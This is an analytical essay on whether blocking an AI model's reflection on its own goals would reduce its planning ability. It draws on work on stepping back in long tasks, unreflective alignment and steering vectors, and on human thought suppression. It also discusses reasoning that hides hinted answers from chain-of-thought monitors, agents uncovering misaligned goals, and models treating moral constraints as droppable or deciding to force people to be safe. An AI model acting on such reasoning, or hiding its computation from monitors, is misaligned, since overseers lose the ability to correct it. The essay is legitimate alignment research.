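# Capability costs of an AI model that blocks reflection on its own goals

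## What does it mean for a model to block reflection on its own goals?

A goal block is any learned tendency that stops an AI model from examining its own goals. The model may plan, calculate and correct itself as usual on everything else, but it does not reason about what it is ultimately trying to bring about or whether its aims fit together. Such a tendency could arise by accident in training, or developers could introduce it on purpose. A model with a goal block might also become worse at reasoning, planning and catching its own errors, or the block might be so narrow that it barely affects these abilities.

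Most of the models discussed here are large language models, which first learn to predict text from an enormous body of writing. Developers then train them further to act as assistants. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure rates the attempt, and the training algorithm makes the behavior that led to a high score more likely. Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A model that also uses tools and takes many steps toward an aim without a person directing each one is called an agent.

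### Goals, drives and two kinds of reflection

A goal here means an outcome that a system keeps working toward when circumstances change. If an agent fails to reach a database by one route and then tries two others, getting the data is one of its goals. This definition is based on behaviour because a language model contains no readable list of its goals. Seth Herd's essay *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025) points out that a model's top-level goals are only implicit in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Neither the model nor its developers know these goals precisely.

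A drive is a learned tendency that pushes a model's thought and action in some direction. This resembles an idea from shard theory, an account of human values by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes values as influences on decisions, formed by reinforcement and activated by particular contexts. For example, when a person sees a friend smile, the brain registers a reward, and the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke, carry more weight next time. Drives in a language model may not form in quite this way, but shard theory is relevant to goal blocks because influences built up piece by piece need not agree. A model may have one drive toward giving users what they ask for and another toward avoiding harm, and these conflict whenever a user asks for something harmful.

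Value-reflection means examining one's own values, noticing where they conflict or are unclear, and revising them. A model that refuses a harmful request has not necessarily reflected on its values, because one drive may simply have outweighed another. To reflect, it would have to notice the conflict, ask which drive should give way and why, and apply the answer to later cases. Error-checking reflection means re-examining one's work on a task to find mistakes, for instance in a calculation or a choice of method. When engineers say that a reasoning model "reflects", they usually mean error-checking. A goal block is meant to stop only value-reflection, and a model that examines its goals and decides to keep them does not have one.

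### An agent with five levels of aims

Suppose a battery company gives an agent a 1,000-hour research project to find out why its batteries lose capacity in the cold. This is a long-horizon task, which means it takes many steps that depend on earlier ones and usually requires the agent to revise its plan as it works. At any moment the agent's aims form a planning stack, in which each level serves the one above it.

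| Level | Aim | A question that reopens it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | What the agent itself is ultimately after | Why serve the user, and what else do the agent's choices promote? |
| 4 | What the user wants: batteries that work in winter | Does the company need an explanation or a remedy? |
| 3 | The research approach: explain the loss from old test records | Would new experiments be more informative? |
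| 2 | Fit a statistical model to those records | Is this the right kind of model? |
| 1 | Fix a bug in the code that loads the data | Is the bug really here? |

Stepping back means returning to a higher level of the stack to choose a different approach. After two days on the bug, the agent might step back to level 2 and find that the statistical model does not need the faulty data. A good planner has to do this at the right moments, and the description of the skill does not specify a level at which stepping back stops.

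Questions at levels 1 to 3 call for error-checking reflection, and questions at level 5 call for value-reflection. Level 4 is harder to classify because working out what the user really wants is part of doing the job well, but it is only one step from asking why the user's wishes should count. Herd imagines an agent that completes a subgoal, asks why it was doing it, finds the answer in the parent goal, and repeats this until it reaches the user's request. It can then hand over the results or ask why once more. Herd thinks it will probably hand over the results on any given occasion, but sees no good reason to assume it always will. In the battery project, a goal block is whatever keeps the agent from moving from level 4 to level 5.

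### Two ways a block can arise

Blocked reflection can come from a dominant drive that steers thought away from conclusions likely to overturn it. The most detailed account of such a mechanism, Steven Byrnes's *Valence & Beliefs* (2023), is about people. It starts from the claim that the brain continually rates thoughts as appealing or unappealing and tends to drop the unappealing ones. Someone who dislikes the prospect of doubting a belief learns from experience that engaging honestly with a good counterargument often ends in doubt. Because people plan ahead, even starting to engage becomes unpleasant, so the person never opens a book that argues against the belief. Scott Alexander's *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* gives the everyday example of people who suspect they are behind on their taxes and dread opening their budgeting program. They learn not to check,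 but they don't come to believe that the taxes are paid.

If the belief is "this aim is worth pursuing", the same steps produce a goal block, and no part of the mind has to intend it. Byrnes also says the mechanism fails where errors have prompt consequences. Hardly anyone engages in wishful thinking about whether there is an umbrella in their bag, because people who are wrong get wet and learn from it. Avoidance survives in areas such as politics, where errors have no prompt consequences. Level 5 of the planning stack seems closer to politics, since a training task will usually score the agent's results and not its understanding of its own aims.

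It is uncertain how far this applies to language models. Byrnes expects some motivated reasoning in any AI that can apply its full intelligence and motivation to directing its own thinking, but he excludes GPT-4, the leading language model of 2023. It is less clear whether today's reasoning models belong in that class, because reinforcement learning has shaped them through their own chains of thought. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reports that models trained on an objective and then given written rules that conflicted with it produced plausible-sounding justifications for breaking the rules. So a trained drive can bias a model's written reasoning in its own favour, but that falls short of stopping the model from examining the drive itself.

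The other origin is deliberate training, motivated by a worry about alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, discuss reflective stability, the problem of designing alignment mechanisms that an AI would not disable if it had the option. Unreflective alignment, which is good behaviour that lasts only as long as the model does not examine its own values, lacks this stability. The behaviour need not be fake, and the model might be helpful and honest in every conversation as long as that examination never begins. A developer who suspects that a model is like this has an obvious reason to train it not to reflect on its values.

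Herd suggests that developers could try to block this reflection by supervising the steps of a model's reasoning, as well as its results, until reasoning about top-level goals became as rare as other prohibited content. They could also provoke such reasoning during training in order to train it away. Developers have a financial reason to do this too, since customers do not want to pay for an agent's thoughts on autonomy. The result would be a strong general reasoner with what Herd calls a "lacuna", or gap, in its thinking about itself. He doubts that the gap would last, because noticing it seems to require almost the same abilities as debugging complex code or understanding human minds. He presents this as an intuition and hopes that it is wrong.

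Not every developer wants its models to block reflection on their own goals. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character the company intends for its Claude models, encourages Claude to explore questions about its own existence and to treat its values as its own, to "explore and build on". The company also wants to avoid Claude masking or suppressing any internal states it may have. If Claude finds itself reasoning toward helping someone gain outsized power, the document says it should take this as a strong signal that it has been manipulated or compromised. This rule limits how far Claude should trust a conclusion, but Claude can still examine its values. The document describes what Anthropic intends, and the company concedes that parts of Claude's character and cognition will probably not match it.

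### Where a block can sit

The shallowest block affects only what the model says. Training can teach a model to tell users that it has no goals of its own without changing how it reasons about those goals. This kind of block should do little harm to the battery project, because the agent can still do all the reasoning the project requires.

A block can also act on the chain of thought, so that the agent never writes down the level-5 question. The agent may still be considering the question, because a model's written reasoning can differ from its internal computation. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint toward one answer. When the hint changed the answer, the written reasoning often defended the new choice without mentioning the hint. The researchers then trained probes, which are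 small classifiers that read a model's activations, the numbers its layers produce as it processes text. A probe run before the model had written anything predicted these rationalisations about as well as a monitoring model that read the entire chain of thought, and a probe run after the reasoning did better than the monitor. In two of the three models, a probe could also identify the hinted answer more than 86% of the time when the reasoning never mentioned the hint. The hints concerned exam questions rather than goals, but the result makes it unsafe to infer that a model isn't computing something just because it doesn't appear in the chain of thought.

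Deeper down, a block can act on the internal computation itself. Researchers already intervene there with steering vectors, directions that they add to a model's activations or remove from them to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a direction that tracks how closely a model keeps to its default assistant character. Coding and writing tasks kept the models near the assistant end, while users who pressed them to reflect on their own processes moved them away from it. The researchers then put a floor under the activations. If h is the activation at a layer, v the assistant direction and τ the threshold, the rule is

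h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

which leaves h alone when its component along v is above τ and otherwise raises that component to τ. In the two models they tested, this cut harmful answers to role-play attacks by nearly 60%, with no loss across four benchmarks covering instruction-following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. It is tempting to read this as a free goal block. But the floor stabilises a character, and a model might examine its values perfectly well in the assistant's voice. The benchmarks also consist of short tasks, a long way from 1,000 hours of research.

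Finally, the model may lack the knowledge it needs to reflect on its goals. Anthropic warns that training may give a model flawed values without the model being aware of it, and that a model's introspective reports may not match what happens inside it. Such a model could freely ask the level-5 question and get a wrong answer or no answer. Developers could also cause this deliberately by leaving facts about the model and its training out of the training data, although a capable model might infer some of them from its own behaviour.

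### Three kinds of cost

The most direct drawback is the computation needed to run the filter. To keep reasoning away from a topic, some part of the computation has to detect when the reasoning is heading there, and do so repeatedly over a long project. This can take very little compute. The floor that Lu and colleagues imposed needs little more than one vector multiplication per token at each of 8 or 16 layers, which is negligible beside the rest of the model's work. A filter that has to judge meaning would need more, as would one that lets the agent develop a thought and then makes it discard the thought and start over.

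Even a perfectly narrow block can make a model miss useful conclusions. For example, the battery agent might have an unnoticed drive toward results that look finished. It would pick the tidier analysis at every fork, and each choice would pass error-checking at level 2 because it is defensible on its own. The agent could see the pattern only by asking what its choices have in common, which is a question about level 5. How much this matters depends on the task and the drives, and the agent loses nothing by not looking if nothing at level 5 distorts the work.

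Leakage is the spread of a block's effects to thoughts or tasks it was not meant to cover. Training that penalises "why am I doing this?" at level 5 may teach the agent to avoid that question everywhere. At hour 400, the agent could still be fitting statistical models to the old test records, even though they have plainly failed to explain the capacity loss, because it no longer steps back to level 3. Leakage could be by far the largest of the three costs, since questions at every level of the stack have much the same form. It also depends the most on how the model generalises from its training, which is difficult to predict without experiments.

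### Why the price matters

If blocking reflection on its goals makes a model much less capable, then competition between developers and training for capability may both work against the block, and capable models may end up examining their conflicting drives and resolving them. Developers who rely on unreflective alignment would then lose it in their most capable systems. It is unclear how the models would resolve these conflicts. Herd lists several possible outcomes, including a model concluding that its goal is to be helpful in the way its creators meant, or that harmlessness outranks everything else and justifies forcing people to be safe.

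If blocking reflection barely reduces a model's capabilities, very capable models may keep drives they have never examined, including bad ones. Such a model could do excellent research for years with a flaw it would never find by reflecting, so any correction would have to come from outside. Anthropic argues that humans should keep enough oversight to correct a model's flaws, partly because the model may not be aware of them.

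Few experiments directly test which of these is closer to the truth. In September 2025, Herd looked for studies of what happens when models reason about their goals and found none on exactly that question. By his account, the closest was a study by Lucassen and colleagues, which tested whether models of the GPT-4 generation move sensibly from subgoals to parent goals but did not test the models' own goals. Most of the evidence on capability loss is therefore by analogy, from people who avoid examining their aims and from models whose reflection or self-description researchers have suppressed for other reasons.

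## Why would a capable planner need to question its goals?

The most detailed argument that a goal block would reduce capability comes from Lucassen and colleagues, who presented it as a warning about alignment. They claim that long-horizon tasks require stepping back, and argue that a model has to learn this skill in a general form that works at any level of the planning stack. The agent will then also use it near the top of the stack, where its values are. If all of this is right, preventing an agent from examining its values would interfere with a skill it needs for ordinary work.

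### Why long tasks require stepping back

Planning resembles a search through a tree in which each fork is a decision and each path from trunk to leaf is a complete plan. With four options at every fork and 20 decisions per plan, the tree contains 4²⁰ plans, or about a trillion. Depth-first search follows one path to its end and, if that fails, backs up only to the nearest fork with an untried option. Breadth-first search examines every option at the first fork, then every option at the next level of forks, and so on. Neither method is practical for a tree of this size. A depth-first planner that takes a wrong turn at the first fork must rule out about 275 billion plans before it returns to that fork. A breadth-first planner must keep track of about a million partial plans after ten decisions.

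In the battery project, an agent that never steps back would work depth-first, spending all 1,000 hours on the old test records and swapping one statistical model for another. An agent that steps back constantly would work breadth-first, giving four hours each to 250 approaches and finishing none of them.

Lucassen and colleagues distinguish static planning (making a good plan from scratch) from dynamic planning (adapting the plan as new information comes in). An agent that is good at static but bad at dynamic planning can complete only the tasks that its original plan happens to fit. They offered this in 2024 as speculation about what long-horizon work would require, and later results mostly support it. *COMPASS* (2025), a paper on long-horizon agents, includes revising plans in its description of a long-horizon task. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied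 language-model agents in simple environments with known rules. Agents that chose whichever next step looked best made short-sighted commitments early on, and the damage grew over time and was hard to undo.

*AgentRewind* (2026) compares agents that continue from wherever an error left them with agents that can return to an earlier state. The agents that could go back had a modest advantage on short tasks and a much larger one on medium and long tasks. Restoring an earlier state differs from returning to a higher aim, but both keep an agent from building on a mistake. Researchers read through 47 failed runs by Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview on *OdysseyArena* (2026), a benchmark of long interactive tasks. In 38 of them the agent settled too early on a poor strategy, and in 13 it kept repeating invalid actions after explicit negative feedback.

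Models also reconsider too much. *SmartSwitch* (2025) reports that reasoning models often drop promising lines of thought before exploring them properly, especially on hard problems and in wrong answers. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) found that, in 6,000 attempts at competition mathematics, the incorrect ones contained more revision and more late bursts of it. These are correlations, and a hard problem could cause both the revising and the wrong answer. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) found the opposite correlation in models that reason in their activations without writing anything down. Those models reversed a settled answer on 32% of questions, and their accuracy was 34% higher on these than on the rest.

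The harm from a badly timed switch depends on what the model abandons. According to *ARBOR* (2026), a model that abandons an unfinished line of reasoning mostly wastes text, because it usually reaches the answer anyway, often by returning to the same line. Abandoning a complete and correct solution is worse, since the model rarely goes back to it. Between a sixth and a third of the failed attempts contained a correct solution at some point.

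*Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) has a small mathematical model of when switching pays. An agent has several approaches, and approach i succeeds on any attempt with probability θᵢ. After a failure, the agent switches with probability ρ to one of the others at random. If it starts with approach i with probability pᵢ and gets two attempts, its gain over repeating the first approach is

ρ · Σ pᵢ (1 − θᵢ)(mᵢ − θᵢ),

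where mᵢ is the average success rate of the other approaches. Suppose that new experiments would explain the battery loss half the time and the old records a tenth of the time. Switching after a failure then pays if the agent's first choice is the experiments less than about 64% of the time. So it can pay even for an agent that usually chooses well, because a failure is evidence that this time it chose badly.

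### The Counterfactual Priority Change criterion

Lucassen and colleagues propose a general rule for when an agent should step back, which they call the Counterfactual Priority Change (CPC) criterion. The agent should step back if, and only if, planning again from some item on its stack, using everything it now knows, would lead to a different next step.

An agent that reviews its plan before the criterion holds will choose the same next action and waste the time it spent on the review. If it reviews the plan later, it wastes all the work it did after the point when a review would have made it drop the plan. Suppose a full review in the battery project takes half an hour. An agent that reviews its plan after every hour of work spends a third of its time on reviews, and after most of them it goes back to the bug it was fixing. An agent that never reviews its plan loses no time until the plan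 stops making sense, but all its work after that is wasted.

The researchers also give the rule as an algorithm. In slightly plainer notation, it runs:

```
1  S = the current stack, highest aim first
2  I = the information the agent has now
3  SP(I, aims) = a static planner that fills in the levels below the aims
4  for i = 1, 2, ... up to the length of S:
5      prefix = the first i items of S
6      if SP(I, prefix) ends in a different step from S:
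7          return prefix + SP(I, prefix)
8  return S
```

Line 7 differs from the published version, which keeps the whole prefix but plans from the prefix without its last item. The published version would tend to fill one level twice. The version here matches the criterion as the researchers state it in words.

Suppose the battery agent is fixing the bug at level 1 when it learns from a note in the archive that the company never tested its batteries below freezing, so the old records can't explain what happens in the cold. Lines 1 to 3 set out the agent's five aims, its information (which now includes the note) and its ability to plan from scratch. Line 4 starts the loop at i = 1. The first item on the stack is level 5, so line 5 keeps only the agent's ultimate aim, and the planner works out levels 4 to 1 again. Say the agent concludes that it should still help the company make batteries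 that work in winter, but that this now requires new experiments, beginning with a request for test cells. Line 6 compares "request test cells" with "fix the bug". They differ, so line 7 returns the new stack and the agent stops working on the bug. Without the note, each pass would have ended in "fix the bug" again, and line 8 would have left the stack unchanged.

Later passes keep more of the stack fixed. At i = 2 the agent takes levels 5 and 4 for granted and plans the research again, at i = 3 it also keeps the approach, and at i = 5 there is nothing left to plan. A goal block has the same effect as starting the loop at i = 2. This wouldn't hurt the battery agent when it finds the note, because the second pass also leads to new experiments. But the agent can discover only in the first pass that level 4 no longer follows from level 5, meaning that its deeper aims don't support serving this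 user.

Researchers on planning robots had nearly the same rule in the 1990s. Their agents had beliefs, desires, and intentions, which are outcomes an agent has committed to bringing about. *Robots with the Best of Intentions* (Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues, 1999) calls an agent optimal if it deliberates whenever this would change its intentions and never otherwise. *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2001) acknowledges that this describes the right behaviour without saying how to achieve it. An agent usually can't know whether deliberating will change its intentions until it has done so, so in practice it has to estimate.

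Schut and Wooldridge tested such estimates in Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and disappear and an agent scores by reaching them. A "bold" agent never reconsidered a plan before completing it, a "cautious" agent reconsidered before every move, and an "adaptive" agent used the rate at which new holes appeared to estimate whether reconsidering was worthwhile. When planning took no time, the adaptive agent scored best however fast the world changed. When planning was slow, it scored about as well as the bold agent but made far fewer moves. This is good evidence that the timing of reconsideration matters, although none of these agents could evaluate whether holes were worth reaching.

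Schut and Wooldridge, in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, describe the trade-off more generally: reasoning about its own reasoning helps an agent recover from errors in its deliberation, but computation is limited and the agent eventually has to act. Lucassen and colleagues don't expect real agents to follow the criterion exactly, because planning again from every level before every action would be slow and take a lot of computation. They predict that agents will come closer to it as they become more capable.

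### From methods to values

The second premise, that models learn stepping back in a general form, is plausible because the skill is useful in almost every kind of task. A programmer who gives up on a bug fix does much the same thing as a mathematician who gives up on a lemma or a traveller who turns back from a closed road. A model trained on many kinds of long task will see varied examples of stepping back, and learning a single habit may be simpler than learning a separate one for each task and level.

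The third premise follows from the criterion if the criterion also applies to the agent's highest-level goals. An agent with unreflective alignment has, by definition, some high-level aim that it would give up if it considered the aim explicitly. Giving up the aim would probably change what the agent does next, so an agent that follows the criterion will step back. Lucassen and colleagues describe such an agent as falsely believing that its actions serve its highest aims. The belief survives because the agent never checks it, and checking it would both improve the agent's planning and end its alignment.

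It is also unclear what would exempt a language model's top-level goal from being questioned. Herd points out that only some kind of tag or status separates the user's request from the subgoals the agent has created.

### What Lucassen and colleagues tested

Lucassen and colleagues looked for early signs of this problem in OpenAI's 2024 models. Those models are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

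The first experiment measured whether a model reconsiders its approach when the criterion requires it. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 solved quadratic equations, with instructions to start by factoring and change to the quadratic formula only if necessary. The researchers intended to use only equations that don't factor, to force a switch. They cut each written solution every 50 characters, and a GPT-4 judge with 98.5% accuracy on a test set located the point where the model changed method. They also interrupted the model at intervals and asked whether it should try a different approach. A model that followed the criterion perfectly would answer yes only at the point where it switched.

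GPT-4 became noticeably more likely to answer yes just before it switched, which is roughly what we would expect if it used the criterion imperfectly. GPT-3.5-turbo showed almost the opposite pattern. The researchers inferred that more capable models follow the criterion more closely, but two models and one type of problem are weak evidence of a trend. They also tried several wordings of the question, which gave significantly different answers, and chose one arbitrarily. Both of the paper's example equations can be factored. In one, the model gets as far as 5(x − 5)² = 0, from which the answer is obvious, and then changes to the formula anyway, so at least that switch was a waste of time by the criterion's own standard.

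The second experiment used a multi-armed bandit, a game in which a player repeatedly chooses between levers with unknown average payouts. The three levers paid 50, 100 and 150 on average, and the researchers varied how much the payouts fluctuated. In early trials, models that chose by intuition often kept pulling the first lever because its payout looked high. The researchers then reworded the instructions to encourage exploration. GPT-3.5-turbo did worst overall, but none of the three GPT-4 versions was consistently better than the others. No model reliably settled on the best lever, whereas simple specialised algorithms do. The researchers saw no obvious trend with scale in this test and had too little data for formal statistics.

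The third experiment came closest to value-reflection. The researchers took random sets of six cards from Dominion, a deck-building card game, and asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 which card they preferred in every possible pair. Sometimes the answers formed a cycle, with card A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Someone with such preferences will pay a little for each swap and end up with the card they started with. The researchers showed each model its own cycles and asked whether it wanted to remove them. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo and, unlike GPT-3.5-turbo, chose to remove them 100% of the time under all six wordings of the question.

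This shows that GPT-4 responded negatively to an inconsistency that someone had pointed out. It did not have to find the cycle itself, and the researchers did not test whether its later choices changed. Preferences between cards are also only a means to winning the game, so removing a cycle is closer to error-checking reflection than to value-reflection. Lucassen and colleagues are unsure what the smaller number of cycles means for alignment. More capable models may be approaching a stable set of preferences that still allows people to correct them, or one that doesn't.

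### Newer tests of the same skill

More recent studies leave little doubt that models change course without being told to. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that agents doing long research tasks frequently abandon their search direction, so their early confidence is a poor predictor of success. Lucassen and colleagues had to send their models down the wrong path to observe a switch, but researchers can now study switches that agents make in ordinary work.

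It is less certain whether the skill is general. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) examined how distilled models, which learn from the outputs of stronger models, choose between reasoning straight through and backtracking. The distilled models chose based on irrelevant features of the wording rather than the structure of the problem. They tended to backtrack on factual questions, where it hurt, and to reason straight through on arithmetic with altered rules, where backtracking would have helped. This looks more like a collection of surface habits than a general rule about when to reconsider. Models that learn by reinforcement on long tasks may do better, since bad timing reduces their reward.

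*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) includes a game in which the player picks one kind of sea animal and tries to fill a net with it. Psychologists designed the game to study why people stick with goals they would do better to abandon. Most of the models differed from people, and from one another, in how committed they were to a goal. Human behavior may therefore be an unreliable guide to when a model will drop a goal, even in a simple game.

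In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), six models repeatedly revised their own prompts, with nine runs each. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as values in most runs of every model, and no run produced a value oriented toward deception, power-seeking or harm. The models mostly kept the values they had stated, which is mildly reassuring about where reflection leads, but the results concern only stated values. GPT-4o kept the same vocabulary for over 100 rounds while making changes that a blind judge couldn't tell apart, which suggests repetition more than examination. The study also doesn't show whether a model that reconsiders its values does better work.

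### Goals in a network are imprecise

The CPC algorithm needs a first item. An agent can't plan downward from level 5 without some idea of what level 5 is, and a language model may not have one. Herd bases a separate argument on this, which doesn't depend on how well stepping back generalises.

Herd thinks a capable planner has a reason to question its goals because misunderstanding a goal is an obstacle to achieving it. He accepts that questioning a top-level goal makes little sense if the only possible result is to change it, since an agent whose goal is to fetch coffee will not fetch it if it decides to do something else. But he thinks goals in a neural network are bound to be somewhat vague, because a network spreads meaning over many weights and the meaning shifts with context. "Be helpful" could mean one thing when a model is debugging code and something slightly different when it is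 advising a grieving user, with no exact definition behind either. An agent that wants to be helpful therefore has a reason to work out what that involves.

Herd also thinks agents will need to rank their goals. An agent with several open-ended goals can't pursue all of them at full effort, and if it has lasting memory, a minor goal could gradually displace a major one. It therefore has a reason to settle on priorities and protect them, but it should first find out which goals matter most, and this leads it to examine them.

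For the battery project, this argument is most convincing at level 4. An agent that finds out whether the company wants an explanation or a remedy will clearly do better work. The benefit is less certain at level 5. If the agent has drives both to please the company and to report unwelcome results, deciding in advance which should take priority could prevent a muddled final report. Either way, the agent would spend most of the 1,000 hours doing the same things. Herd allows that closer inspection might change only the nuances and exact boundaries of a goal.

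A commenter on Herd's essay distinguishes reasoning about a goal from changing it. People can ask why they get thirsty and even wish they didn't, but they can't decide to stop getting thirsty. The commenter suspects that training has built instruction-following into language models at least as deeply as thirst is built into people. If so, a developer could let a model think about its goals without much risk, and would have less reason to install a goal block.

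### Where the argument could fail

The stepping-back argument works only if all three of its premises are true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, there would be only about a 50% chance that all three were. The evidence for them also varies. There is good evidence that long tasks require well-timed changes of approach, mixed evidence that models learn this as a general skill, and almost none on whether the skill extends to a model's own values.

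The reasoning is also anthropomorphic. A planning stack is a convenient description of what an agent does, but it may not correspond to anything in the network. A model could handle long tasks by making very good first choices, or by working fast enough that starting again takes little time. The software around a model could control when it abandons an approach, so the model might never need a general habit of stepping back. Even the argument's account of human planning is doubtful, since many people are good at changing methods but seldom review their goals.

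Changing methods and questioning goals may be separate skills, and the robot research shows that a planner can have the first without the second. In *Intention reconsideration in theory and practice*, Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues describe Milou, a simulated robot that collects potato crisps from two rooms in a factory and takes them to a laboratory for testing. On the way to room A, Milou finds the main door closed. The only other route is a cluttered corridor, so the robot reconsiders and goes to room B first. When it returns, the door is still closed, so it reconsiders again, finds no better option and takes the corridor. Milou can revise its plan, but it can't question whether the crisps should be tested. In the formal model, deliberation uses the robot's beliefs and intentions to produce new intentions, and the desires behind them are fixed from the start.

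Milou's designers could draw this boundary because they wrote the planner by hand. A language model learns to plan from data, so its developers would have to train it to observe the boundary, which might or might not work for the upper levels alone. Still, Milou shows that good planning doesn't logically require an agent to question whom it serves.

An agent may also encounter little that prompts it to step back as far as level 5. In most of the examples above, stepping back follows a failure. If the old records don't explain the battery loss, that is evidence against the approach at level 3, but it has almost no bearing on whether to serve the company. Very hard tasks could be an exception. Herd reproduces a list by Jeremy Gillen, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, of unintended goals that a model might pick up in training. One item is reflection brought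 on by difficulty. When a training task seems impossible, the model usually has to reconsider what is important and which assumptions it can drop, and it may come to treat some of its moral constraints as droppable assumptions. An agent doing frontier research would often meet such tasks.

Finally, the criterion measures waste by the agent's own highest aim, which may not be what the user cares about. Suppose the battery agent would discover on reflection that it prefers elegant mathematics to helping companies. By the criterion, it wastes every hour it spends on batteries without noticing this. But the company is paying for those hours, so a block that keeps the agent at work harms the company only through leakage, or if the hidden preference is already distorting the research.

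## Do people lose ability when they avoid examining their own goals?

People seem to be a counterexample to the claim that a capable planner must question its goals. Many do skilled work for decades and seldom ask what it is ultimately for. James Lucassen, who developed the stepping-back argument, raised this objection himself. People follow default courses of action and put a lot of resources into purposes that no longer make sense, yet an AI with only human competence could still speed up research a great deal. AI systems may turn out to be like people, good at stepping back from low-level plans but worse at stepping back from high-level goals. In that case, Lucassen thinks, developers could keep an unreflectively aligned model on track with only a limited ability to read its thoughts, perhaps even a model as intelligent as a very intelligent person. He doesn't know whether the imbalance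 is peculiar to humans or would persist at higher levels of intelligence.

### Life plans seldom fail

Jeremy Gillen accepts the observation and gives his own neuroscience degree as an example. He stayed to finish it, but with proper reflection he would have realized a couple of years earlier that it was useless for his goals. He explains the pattern differently, however, arguing that people usually step back because an approach has failed. Small plans fail all the time, whereas most life plans are fairly easy to carry out and rarely show clear signs of failure, so people have little occasion to review them. Hard research fails often and completely, so an AI doing it would have frequent reasons to review its higher-level goals.

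Lucassen conceded that this significantly weakens the analogy. He had wanted to answer that even total failure makes a person question only some of their higher-level goals, and he looked for an example in his own work on AI alignment. He expected to remember failures that had made him abandon large parts of a plan without questioning whether he should be doing alignment research at all, but he realised that they had made him question it. He still thought that developers could try to allow stepping back where the work needs it and stop it where it is dangerous, although they would have more attempts to catch. Gillen concluded that training an AI not to reflect is not worth pursuing, at least for large-scale thinking.

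This exchange is based on two people's memories of their own careers. Researchers who fail repeatedly may well ask whether to change fields, because they chose their field. But the company gave the battery agent its task, so Gillen's argument is strong up to level 4 and weaker at level 5.

Another participant in the discussion proposed deliberately reproducing the human pattern by training an agent to notice recent, low-level mistakes quickly while leaving it slow to notice older, higher-level ones. The agent would be somewhat inefficient and would occasionally need a restart when it got stuck. One reply was that this would limit the agent to moderately hard problems, because failing to notice old mistakes is a serious disability. Many people already work under a version of this arrangement, since a manager or funder may cancel a project they would have continued.

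Lucassen also has a thought experiment about how a block could damage a person's abilities. A villain rewires a man's brain overnight so that his top priority is to build a giant mound of dirt. After 48 hours of shovelling, the man would normally ask himself why he was doing this. Suppose the villain can discard every course of events in which the man asks that question. As the pressure to ask grows, more of the remaining courses will be ones in which the man's thinking has broken down more generally, and he will shovel badly. The villain could instead block the question directly, but doing so clumsily might prevent the man from stepping back from the task at all, so that he never pauses for water and dies having built only a small mound.

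### What thought suppression does to people

In the closest experiments, people try to suppress a much simpler thought. Daniel Wegner and colleagues introduced the best-known design in 1987. Participants spend several minutes thinking and signal whenever a white bear comes to mind. One group first tries to suppress the thought, and later everyone may think about anything. People who suppressed the thought have it more often afterwards than people who didn't, a famous result known as a rebound.

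Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, pooled 31 studies that compared people told to suppress a thought with people told to concentrate on it. With nothing else to do, suppressors had the thought far less often (d = −1.38, where d is the gap between the groups in standard deviations). This is weak evidence that suppression works, since the other group was trying to have the thought. When participants also had to do something demanding, such as memorising a string of numbers, suppressors had the thought *more* often than people who were trying to think it (d = 0.34). Some of that gap may come from the comparison group, because a second task also makes it harder to concentrate on a thought.

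The rebound was small (d = 0.19) and no longer statistically significant after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. Niczyporuk (2025) adds in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* that the effect was reversed in 46% of the cases Wang and colleagues analysed. Niczyporuk concludes that the evidence for a rebound is insufficient and that healthy people can suppress thoughts effectively.

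Wegner explained the results with two mental processes. The first is a deliberate, effortful search for other things to think about, and the second is a nearly effortless scan for the unwanted thought. Doing another task at the same time weakens the search but leaves the scan intact, which keeps the thought close to awareness. If a block on reflecting about goals worked like this, it would be most likely to fail when the agent was busiest.

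*Distracted by the Unthought* (Schuster, Martiny and Schmader, 2015) tested more directly how suppressing thoughts affects the rest of a person's thinking. The researchers gave 113 female students a hard mathematics test of eight problems, scored from −2 to 8. They told a third of the students to suppress any thought unrelated to the test, told another third that such thoughts were normal and harmless, and gave the rest no advice. They also told half of the students that the test would diagnose their mathematical intelligence. Such statements can lower women's scores by reminding them of a stereotype, and the researchers suspected that women respond by suppressing thoughts without being told to.

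The three groups that the researchers expected to suppress thoughts scored lower than the other three, and the difference accounted for about 10% of the variation in scores. But one of those three groups had no instruction to suppress anything, and the study did not measure suppression. The cleanest comparison is between students who had heard nothing about diagnosis. Those told to suppress thoughts averaged 0.50 points, while those given no advice averaged 1.08. With 19 students in each group and widely spread scores, this gap is not statistically significant on its own.

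In another test in the same study, the students did timed mental arithmetic without writing down intermediate results. This task depends heavily on working memory, but the suppressing groups did no worse, which is some evidence against the idea that suppression uses up working memory. The researchers suggest that the test was too easy to show the effect. Students who had learned that stray thoughts were normal did as well on the hard test as any group, so letting a thought pass may impair performance less than suppressing it.

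### Suppression can spread to unrelated memories

A different method, the think/no-think task, gives clearer evidence of successful suppression. Participants learn pairs of words. They then see the first word of a pair and either recall its partner or keep the partner out of mind. On a later test, they remember the suppressed words less well than words from pairs they learned but did not see in between. According to Niczyporuk, two meta-analyses found a small to moderate effect in healthy people, and it replicates better than the rebound.

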